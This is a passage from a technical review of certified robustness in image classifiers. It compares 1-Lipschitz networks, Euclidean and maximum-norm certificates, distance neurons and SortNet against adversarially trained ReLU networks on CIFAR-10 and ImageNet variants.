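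The need for more data therefore seems to come largely from robustness, but the early plateau may be specific to certified networks. Altstidl and colleagues contrast the plateau with earlier results for adversarial training, where larger networks made better use of additional images. However, their 1-Lipschitz networks were fairly small, and a better architecture can raise the certified accuracy reached with generated data. Hu, Leino and colleagues started with a LiResNet trained with generated images, which certified 70.0% of CIFAR-10. Adding fully connected layers and making them orthogonal raised this to 75.6%, before they improved the generated data.

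The same paper compares its network with randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25. The 1-Lipschitz network reached 87.0% clean and 69.5% certified accuracy, while the best smoothing method reached 91.2% and 79.3%. That method relies on pretrained models and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. Still, it shows that a classifier can be both more accurate on clean images and more robust at this radius than the 1-Lipschitz network.

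## What does the constraint itself cost?

On CIFAR-10, a 1-Lipschitz architecture can come within about one point of an ordinary network's clean accuracy if the loss doesn't require large margins, so the constrained layers alone reduce accuracy only slightly. Accuracy falls more when a single Lipschitz constant has to certify the predictions. Adversarial training, which provides no certificate, can produce networks that are both more accurate and harder to attack than Lipschitz-constrained ones with a similar layout. These gaps would be unsurprising if no classifier could be both robust and accurate, and whether one can depends partly on the distances between classes.

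### Are the classes far enough apart?

If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust at both beyond a radius of D/2. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how close the nearest images of different classes are in four datasets, using the maximum norm, the largest difference in any single colour value.

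| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack size, with exceptions for a few images. The training figure for SVHN leaves out three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of ImageNet's classes, also has some duplicates and very noisy images.

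The Euclidean distance between two images is at least as large as the maximum-norm distance, so CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart. Certifying both images of a pair at radius 36/255 requires a distance of 0.28, so this bound alone doesn't show that every pair is far enough apart. However, the fully connected network certified almost every CIFAR-10 training image at radius 1. Certified regions of different classes cannot overlap, so any two of those images with different certified classes must be at least 2 apart, which is more than the required 0.28.

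Yang and colleagues also proved that sufficient separation makes an accurate robust classifier possible. For two classes A and B, their classifier is, apart from a scaling factor,

f(x) = ½ · (distance from x to B − distance from x to A),

and it predicts A when f is positive. Moving x by some length changes each distance by at most that length, so f is 1-Lipschitz. For an image in A, the distance to A is zero, so f equals half the distance to the nearest image in B. That is also the certified radius, and for the closest pair of images no classifier can do better at both. The theorem mentions only neighbourhoods of the images, but the triangle inequality holds everywhere, so the bound is global. With more classes, the classifier picks the class at the smallest distance and achieves the same radius.

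The 1-Lipschitz constraint is therefore compatible with perfect robust accuracy on separated classes. But the formula requires the distance to every possible image of a class, including those nobody has collected. If it uses only training images, it becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gets fewer than half of CIFAR-10's test images right on raw pixels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on finite datasets don't prove the classes are separated in general. They consider close pairs rare enough not to limit accuracy on the test sets, and blame existing training methods for the observed tradeoff. The adversarially trained networks they examined did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout narrowed that gap for two of the training methods.

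### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. Each input has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

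With η = 3/√d, the average of the weak features has the same sign as the label for 99.9% of inputs. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can make the weak features look like those of the opposite class. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy against this attacker.

This is because an attacked input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class with a misleading one. Misleading strong features occur in 5% of unaltered inputs, so a classifier that makes errors on at most 1% of all unaltered inputs can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of that 5%. The same limit applies to the attacked inputs that look like them, so robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy.

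The example depends heavily on the norm used to measure perturbations. Changing d features by 2η each is a small change in the maximum norm, but its Euclidean length is 2η√d = 6. Reversing the strong feature is easier for a Euclidean attacker because it takes a length of only 2. The sum of the weak features divided by √d is a 1-Lipschitz score with 99.9% clean accuracy and a certified radius of at least 1 on 97.7% of inputs.

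The same conflict can arise in the Euclidean norm if a single small feature, with value ηy, replaces the weak ones. Inputs from different classes can then be as little as 2η apart, and the attacker can cross that distance. The proof works because the perturbation can turn an input of one class into a plausible input of the other. At radius 36/255, this is impossible for almost all pairs of CIFAR-10 training images.

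Tsipras and colleagues also make a weaker claim that separation doesn't refute. Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, ordinary networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features that robust training stops them from using. CIFAR-10 has such features, as the earlier experiment with small principal components showed. They also trained networks against Euclidean attacks on training sets of different sizes. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it on the full datasets. More data helps robust networks, but over this range it helped ordinary networks more.

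Prach and Lampert doubt that a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness explains the gap in image classification, because people are both accurate and robust. But Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore fragile features. Human vision therefore shows that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but it may still fall a few points short of an unconstrained network.

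### What the altered architecture costs

Prach and Lampert's results show more directly how much the layers reduce accuracy. Their ordinary convolutional network reached 94% clean accuracy, and their 1-Lipschitz design reached 93.2% with one loss and 76.8% with another. It uses MaxMin instead of ReLU and has no max pooling or batch normalization between layers, yet its better result is less than one point below the ordinary network's.

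Both losses divide the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t, and differ only in the value of t. If the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 have equal scores, the standard deviation is 0.3 times the margin. With t = 0, the division therefore turns every positive margin into 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33. With t = 1/10, a margin of 0.02 becomes only 0.19, while 0.2 becomes 1.25 and 1 becomes 2.5.

With t = 0, each layer has to satisfy the norm limit, but training does not reward efficient use of the permitted slope. The 0.8-point difference from the ordinary network therefore estimates how much accuracy is lost by altering the layers. Requiring margins under the same limits lowers accuracy by a further 16.4 points. Prach and Lampert varied t between the two settings and found no value that gave both high clean and high certified accuracy.

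The AOC networks seem to contradict this result, because each of the two CIFAR-10 designs did worse than the other when Boissin and colleagues swapped their goals. The design for certification, for instance, stalled at 85% clean accuracy. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* describes many differences between the two:

| | Design for accuracy | Design for certification |
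|---|---|---|
| Main part | 16 residual blocks | 16 convolutions in sequence |
| Shortcuts | weighted | none |
| Image edges | padded with zeros | wrap around |
| After the convolutions | averages each channel over all positions | keeps all 8,192 values |
| Fully connected layers | 1 | 5 |
| Parameters | 2.3 million | 41.3 million |
| Epochs in its own setting | 150 | 3,000 |

Some of these choices suit only one goal. Averaging a channel over 16 × 16 positions has a norm of 1/16, so it shrinks every margin unless the network scales the result back up. This does no harm in the accuracy setting, where the loss depends only on the direction of the score vector. The residual blocks also use fewer parameters by relying on depthwise convolutions that turn each channel into two. Having two outputs per channel avoids the theorem that restricts single-channel kernels to shifts. For example, the kernels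 (½, ½) and (½, −½) together preserve a signal's length, although neither does so alone. This design uses parameters efficiently when the goal is accuracy, but 2.3 million may be too few to fit the training images with large margins.

The tuning procedure also made the designs differ more. Boissin and colleagues increased data augmentation until the network no longer fitted all the training images, then raised the required margin and enlarged the network until it fitted them again, and repeated both steps. A network tuned this way for larger margins ends up larger and trains for longer.

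The two findings are compatible because Prach and Lampert looked for a compromise. They chose orthogonal initialization and moved the normalization into the loss. The resulting network certifies about as many images as their usual CPL network (62%), and its clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher than that of the accuracy-tuned AOC network. The AOC swap shows that a 1-Lipschitz design can be poorly suited to a new goal, but it doesn't show that every such design has to be.

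On ImageNet, Boissin and colleagues used much more similar designs for accuracy and robustness. The robust network has different pooling, wrap-around edges and larger kernels, but the same number of parameters. Its clean accuracy is still 26 points lower, so on ImageNet too, requiring margins seems to lower accuracy far more than the choice of design does. But the altered layers may reduce it more there than on CIFAR-10, since the accuracy-tuned network is also about 8 points behind ResNet-50.

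### Orthogonality as a penalty

Ordinary networks often benefit from weights that are nearly orthogonal. *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep Networks?* (Bansal, Chen and Wang, 2018) added several orthogonality penalties to standard residual networks and reported more stable training and higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. These penalties act on the reshaped kernel, which can be orthogonal even if the convolution is not. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead penalized the full convolution's departure from orthogonality, which improved classification further.

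These results agree with the small accuracy gains of Parseval networks, and they make it unlikely that orthogonal filters are inherently worse at recognizing images. But a network trained with a penalty can still exceed the limit in several ways. The singular values can move away from 1 when that lowers the classification loss enough, batch normalization can enlarge any channel, and the last layer can enlarge all the scores. The networks in these studies also didn't have to certify anything. The results therefore provide evidence about the layers, as Prach and Lampert's 93.2% result does, but not about how much accuracy a network loses when it must produce margins under a strict global bound.

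### Attacked accuracy without a certificate

Chiron and colleagues certified their Lipschitz-constrained CIFAR-10 networks at radius 36/255 (0.141) and attacked all their CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at radius 0.5. The table includes an ordinary ResNet-18 trained adversarially.

| Network | Clean | Attacked, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 0.141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
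| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 87.0% | 61.9% | – |

The last two columns use different radii, so they don't directly show how loose the certificates are. For L = 1 and L = 4, certified accuracy is higher only because its radius is smaller. But for L = 128, the certificate misses most of the network's robustness. The network resists every attack at radius 0.5 on 32.8% of the images, while the certificate covers fewer than 1% at less than a third of that radius.

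The margins show how large the discrepancy is. With L = 128, certifying a radius of 0.141 requires a margin of 25.6, which almost none of the images have. Nearly all the images that survive the attacks therefore have a margin below 25.6 that stays positive over a distance of at least 0.5. On the way to the worst point the attacks found, the margin falls by less than 51 per unit of distance on average, while the certificate allows for a fall of √2 × 128 = 181.

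Béthune and colleagues' certificates also became looser as they lowered the temperature. A network with a high slope limit can fit its training images without reaching that limit around them, but the certificate is still calculated from the limit.

The adversarially trained network is 8.8 points more accurate than the L = 4 network on clean images and 10.1 points more accurate under attack. The L = 16 network has nearly the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one but is 15.8 points less accurate under attack. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 6 points, so a robust network with no Lipschitz limit also shows roughly 6 points of the 15-point clean-accuracy gap between the ordinary ResNet-18 and the L = 4 network, but not the other 9.

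This split is only approximate. Adversarial training directly optimizes performance against attacks, while the networks with fixed L used plain cross-entropy. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss of LiST, the method that adjusts L during training, raised its accuracy under attack to 53.0%, still 8.9 points below adversarial training. The architectures also differ, although the constrained networks trained for about 2,200 epochs compared with 200. An undiscovered attack could also lower the ResNet-18's 61.9%, whereas certified accuracy is a guaranteed lower bound on a network's robust accuracy.

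The 9-point gap can also be smaller. The much larger LipNeXt comes within 2 points of the adversarially trained ResNet-18's clean accuracy and still certifies 43.3% of the images at radius 108/255 (about 0.42).

### One constant for the whole input space

A global Lipschitz constant limits the network's slope everywhere, including regions that contain no realistic images. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two images of different classes and a classifier whose output switches abruptly halfway between them. The classifier is as robust as possible at both images because its output is constant around each. But the jump has infinite slope, so the classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant.

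Replacing the jump with a straight ramp of slope 1 between the two images leaves the decision boundary unchanged and makes the certified radius at each image equal to its true distance from the boundary. A global bound therefore need not reduce robustness, but it requires the network to change its scores gradually and efficiently across the empty space between images, where the training data provides little guidance.

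Brau and colleagues describe when the certificate is exact for two classes. If the score is smooth around the boundary and its gradient has length 1 there, the score near the boundary equals the distance to it. Networks designed to have this property are called signed distance classifiers. Where the gradient is shorter than 1, the score grows more slowly than the distance, and the certificate is too small.

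If a function has folds, its certificates can understate its robustness even when its gradient has length 1. For example, |x| + 1 has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Its value is always positive, so the prediction never changes, but the certificate at x = 3 is only 4. MaxMin also folds its inputs, so even a network that preserves the length of every gradient can be more robust than its certificates show.

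### Local bounds

In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculate a separate Lipschitz bound for the region around each image. In a ReLU network, some units output zero throughout that region. These units cannot pass on any change, so the method removes their rows and columns from the neighbouring weight matrices before calculating the norms.

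For example, take a network with one input and the score

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(10x − 50).

The network's layers have norms √101 and √2, so the global Lipschitz bound is their product, about 14.2. At x = 1 the score is 1, so the certified radius is 1/14.2, or about 0.07. But the second unit is off everywhere within a distance of 1 from this point, so the bound can leave it out there. Both norms are then 1, and the certified radius is 1, which is exactly the distance at which the score reaches zero.

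The bound is valid only inside the region used to calculate it, and it must be recalculated for every image. During training, the calculation also depends on weights that keep changing. But the network can have steep slopes far from the images without losing its certificates.

The gain from local bounds on CIFAR-10 was modest. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* lists 77.4% clean and 60.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 for a network with local bounds and 2.3 million parameters. GloRo, which uses a global bound, reached 77.0% and 58.4% with 8.0 million parameters, and BCOP reached 72.2% and 58.2% with 2.6 million. Later networks with global bounds have surpassed all three, so the use of a global bound does not explain why these early networks stayed at about 60% certified accuracy.

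Local bounds also help less in networks with orthogonal layers and MaxMin. MaxMin never switches a unit off, so there are no rows or columns to remove from the weight matrices. If the layers preserve the length of every gradient, the network's slope is the same around every image, and a local bound is no smaller than the global one. Huang and colleagues therefore cap the activations at a learned maximum, which makes units above the cap constant. This allows a tighter local bound but gives up the gradient preservation that orthogonal networks rely on for large margins.

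### Corners and linear pieces

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) gives another reason why certificates fall short. Networks with ReLU or MaxMin are piecewise linear, made of flat pieces joined at folds, but the distance to a decision boundary is generally curved, even if the boundary consists of straight segments.

A 1-Lipschitz function can have the correct decision boundary and still certify less than the true distance to it, as happens near a right-angled corner. Suppose class B occupies the quarter of the plane where x and y are both at most zero, and class A occupies the rest. The function max(x, y) is 1-Lipschitz and has this boundary. At the point (1, 1), it certifies a radius of 1, but the nearest point of class B is the corner, √2 away, so the certificate covers only 71% of the true distance.

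Adding a third linear piece, (x + y)/√2, to the maximum leaves the boundary unchanged and makes the certificate exact along the diagonal. The worst case improves to 92% of the true distance, or 98% with five evenly spaced pieces. In higher dimensions, if ten flat parts of a boundary meet at right angles, the simple maximum certifies as little as 32% of the true distance. The number of pieces needed for a given precision grows exponentially with the dimension.

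Leino concludes that a certified network needs more capacity to produce tight certificates than to represent a robust boundary. This fits LipNeXt's steady improvement with width on ImageNet, although those experiments didn't measure how tight the certificates were. Leino also warns that the extra capacity could worsen overfitting, and recommends developing smooth activations instead. Overfitting did worsen when Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt on CIFAR.

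The drawback of smooth activations is that they have to shorten some gradients to be useful. A smooth function of one variable whose slope is always 1 or −1 has to be a straight line, because the slope cannot jump between the two values. More generally, a smooth layer with as many outputs as inputs can preserve the length of every gradient only if it is a rotation or reflection plus a constant shift. A network with useful smooth activations would therefore have to learn to confine the shortening to directions that don't affect its margins.

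## Does the gap look different when every pixel may change?

The accuracy gap is much larger when an attacker may change every colour value by a small amount, usually up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The best 1-Lipschitz networks for this setting classify about 55% of unaltered test images correctly, 40 points below an ordinary wide residual network. Researchers have also proved that one common family of 1-Lipschitz networks cannot robustly classify some simple datasets under these attacks, and have found another family that can.

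The maximum norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change that a perturbation δ makes to any input value. A network is 1-Lipschitz in this norm if no output changes by more than the largest change in any input. Each class score can then move by as much as ‖δ‖∞, so the certified radius is margin/2 instead of margin/√2. Besides 8/255, papers usually test 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does.

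### What a Euclidean certificate is worth

Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by ε gives a perturbation of Euclidean length √3072 · ε, or about 55.4ε. A Euclidean certificate needs a radius of at least that length to cover it.

| Maximum-norm radius | Euclidean radius needed | Margin needed if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 111/255 | 0.61 |
| 8/255 | 443/255 | 2.46 |

The radius in the first row, 111/255, is just beyond 108/255, the largest that papers on orthogonal networks usually report. BRONet certifies 42.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 108/255, so this conversion certifies at most 42.5% at 2/255. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained with generated images certifies 54.9% at 108/255 and would probably certify about 54% at 111/255.

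The second row requires a Euclidean radius twelve times the usual 36/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* reports that BRONet's accuracy falls to 21.0% under attack at 8/255, so no certification method could give it a certified accuracy above 21.0% at that size.

At 2/255, BRONet is more robust than its certificate shows, with 68.8% accuracy under attack. The factor of 55.4 is exact only if the margin is equally sensitive to all 3,072 values. If the same total sensitivity is spread evenly over a quarter of them, the factor is √768, or 27.7.

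### Why ordinary layers fail in this norm

A certificate designed for the maximum norm avoids the conversion. In this norm, a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. Capping every row's sum at 1 makes each output a weighted average of the inputs, except that weights can be negative and their absolute values can sum to less than 1.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that this cap severely limits what a network can do. Their proof uses Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A simple example is the logical OR of d inputs, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The all-zero input and the d inputs that contain a single 1 are all at distance 1 from each other in the maximum norm, so a nearest-neighbour classifier labels them all correctly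 with a certified radius of ½.

A network with capped rows and a separate activation for each unit does far worse:

1. Switching input i from 0 to 1 changes a first-layer unit by at most |wᵢ|. Over all d switches, the unit's changes add up to at most 1.
2. A unit in the next layer combines such units with a total weight of at most 1, so its changes over the d switches also add up to at most 1. The same holds in every later layer, including for the two class scores.
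3. The changes in both scores together add up to at most 2, so some switch changes them by a total of at most 2/d. That switch has to reverse which class leads, so one of the two inputs has a margin of at most 1/d.

The certified radius for that input is therefore at most 1/(2d). With 3,072 inputs, this bound is 0.04/255, although a radius of ½ is possible. The theorem covers every non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, including AND, majority and parity.

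The proof requires only that the activation be 1-Lipschitz and act on each unit separately, so the absolute value doesn't help here, even though it preserves the length of every gradient. In Euclidean networks, the absolute value is as expressive as MaxMin because the neighbouring layers can rotate pairs of values by 45°. Each rotation has row sums of √2, so the cap would force the network to halve the result of the two rotations. Zhang and colleagues accordingly say their theorem doesn't apply to the Euclidean norm.

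They also proved that these networks approximate the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1 poorly. Their worst error is at least ½ − 1/(2d), while a network that always outputs ½ has a worst error of ½.

The theorem does not apply to MaxMin, because MaxMin compares two units. But comparing values in pairs only halves the number of candidates each round, so finding the largest of 3,072 values takes 12 rounds. A network with fewer than 12 MaxMin layers cannot approximate that maximum well, however wide it is.

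Representing every Boolean function of d inputs takes even more depth, proportional to d. For this task, a MaxMin network is equivalent to a circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. Most Boolean functions need about 2^d/d gates, and a circuit with one output and M layers has at most about 2^(M+1). Earlier maximum-norm networks with MaxMin had at most four layers. On MNIST at radius 0.3, one such network reached 97.0% clean accuracy but only 2.0% certified accuracy.

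### Neurons that measure distance

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, had already replaced the weighted sum with a distance. Their neuron outputs the largest difference between an input and a weight, plus a bias:

u(x) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

For x = (0.2, 0.9) and w = (0.5, 0.4), the differences are 0.3 and 0.5, so the output is 0.5 + b. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some distance in the maximum norm changes its distance to w by at most that much. This limit applies to every neuron in a layer, and therefore to the largest change among them, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. A network built by stacking such layers is also 1-Lipschitz.

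The argument would not work for Euclidean distances. If the outputs of n neurons each change by up to ε, the output vector can change by up to √n · ε in the Euclidean norm, but only by up to ε in the maximum norm.

A single distance neuron can compute a maximum exactly. If all the weights equal −c and the bias is −c, the output is maxᵢ |xᵢ + c| − c, which is maxᵢ xᵢ when c is large enough. For inputs of 0 and 1, the maximum is the logical OR. Two layers can represent every Boolean function.

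Two layers are also enough for an L-infinity distance net to fit a training set robustly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, use one hidden neuron per training image, with the image as its weights, so that each neuron measures the distance to its image. The second layer picks out the nearest image of each class. On CIFAR-10, where training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, this network certifies every training image within a radius of nearly 0.106, over three times 8/255. However, it is equivalent to the nearest-neighbour classifier, which does poorly on new images.

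### Training through a maximum

A distance neuron computes a maximum, which depends on only one of its inputs, so its gradient has a single nonzero entry. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network directly from random weights, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch.

They therefore replaced the maximum during training with

(Σᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

which approaches the largest difference as p grows. They started at p = 8, raised p gradually to 1,000, and used the exact maximum for the last epochs. In the example above, the smaller difference gets a gradient 2.8% as large as the larger one's when p = 8, and practically none when p = 1,000. They also subtracted each neuron's mean output and initialized the layers to be close to the identity.

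This smoothing makes the network much steeper. A layer with d inputs can stretch distances by up to a factor of d^(1/p) in the maximum norm. The CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and five hidden layers of 5,120 neurons, so at p = 8 its Lipschitz bound is (3072 · 5120⁵)^(1/8), or about 568. An image can then have a large margin and still be close to the decision boundary.

The original training used a hinge loss with a threshold of 80/255, although certifying 8/255 requires a margin of only 16/255. Thresholds of 48/255 or less gave lower certified accuracy, even on the training images. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, only 1.62% of the training images had a margin above 80/255 after training. For the rest, the loss rewarded only a larger average margin, the same problem that ordinary cross-entropy causes in Euclidean 1-Lipschitz networks.

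Their new loss starts as mostly cross-entropy with a learned scale. As p grows, it shifts to a hinge loss that ignores misclassified images. With the same architecture, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 33.3% to 40.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.3%.

### SortNet

A distance neuron discards everything except the largest difference. SortNet, which the 2022 paper introduced along with its theorems, can use all of them. Each neuron adds its own biases to the inputs, applies an activation σ, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum:

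wᵀ sort(σ(x + b)),  with Σ|wᵢ| ≤ 1.

Sorting is 1-Lipschitz in this norm. Raising every value by ε raises the kth largest by exactly ε, so changing each value by at most ε cannot move it further. If σ is the absolute value and w = (1, 0, …, 0), the neuron becomes a distance neuron.

Sorting thousands of values separately for each neuron would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues fix the weights at wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. During training, they set each value to zero with probability ρ and take the maximum of the results. The kth largest value is the maximum if it is kept and the k − 1 larger values are set to zero, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). So if no value is negative, the maximum equals the weighted sum on average. For example, with values 0.5 and 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.448. The random zeros also act like dropout and may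 reduce overfitting.

### Compared with networks that have no such constraint

Ordinary ReLU networks can also have certificates in the maximum norm. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives each colour value a range of ±ε and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer. Its bounds are loose because it treats the units as independent. For example, if two units both equal the same colour value x, their difference is always zero, but the calculated range is ±2ε.

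*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains ReLU networks on a mixture of attacked images and interval bounds. Each network also learns to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. After training, a slower verifier splits the ReLUs into on and off cases, taking up to 600 seconds per image. The certified results were the best for ReLU networks when the paper appeared in February 2026.

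The table compares them with the best SortNet results from the 2022 paper. Downscaled ImageNet has all 1,000 classes at 64 × 64 pixels. Except at 8/255, the SortNet models have a small ordinary network on top, certified with interval bounds. All accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet | 67.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
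| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ReLU | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | 41.5 | 40.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ReLU | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet | 25.7 | 21.6 | 18.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | ReLU | 43.9 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet | 14.8 | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | ReLU | 28.6 | 18.4 | 14.1 |

SortNet does better only at a radius of 8/255, where its certified accuracy is five points higher and its clean accuracy is almost the same. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius. At the smaller radii, the ReLU networks are better on every measure, but their certificates take far more computation. Verifying them on downscaled ImageNet took about 12 days, while SortNet certifies the whole CIFAR-10 test set in eight seconds.

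The ReLU networks have no Lipschitz cap, yet at 8/255 they lose as much clean accuracy as SortNet. The adversarially trained network that De Palma's model imitates reaches 78.2% clean accuracy and 41.6% under attack, but the verifier could certify none of the 500 images tested. Making the network certifiable lowered clean accuracy by 23 points and accuracy under attack by 5. At this radius, most of the loss in clean accuracy seems to come from making robustness provable, whether or not the network is 1-Lipschitz by design.

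Adversarial training alone can reach much higher accuracy under attack. Brau and colleagues report 74% for perturbations of 8/255, and the scaling law they cite levels off at about 90%.

### After the limit was removed

On MNIST at radius 0.3, replacing MaxMin layers with distance neurons raised certified accuracy from 2.0% to 92.6%. The training methods also differed, but the size of the gain fits the theorem, especially since the pixels of handwritten digits are nearly all black or white. In this norm, the proven limit on what MaxMin layers can express probably caused much of the low accuracy, and distance neurons removed that limit. Researchers have no comparable result for the Euclidean norm, where the N-function showed a gap in expressive power that hardly affected accuracy on images.

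On CIFAR-10, removing the limit was not enough to close the gap. Distance networks could already express a robust fit when their certified accuracy at 8/255 was only 33.3%, and a new loss then added 6.8 points. SortNet's extra flexibility added only 0.3 points to the best distance network's result at that radius, though it added 2.8 points at 2/255. Loose certificates explain little of SortNet's remaining gap, because its accuracy under attack is only about one point higher than its certified accuracy.

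Generalization remains a problem. Altstidl and colleagues raised SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 from 9.2% to 17.3% by adding a million generated images to the training data, a larger gain than on CIFAR-10. De Palma's ReLU networks may lead at small radii partly because they are convolutional, while SortNet is fully connected. Zhang and colleagues left a convolutional SortNet to future work.
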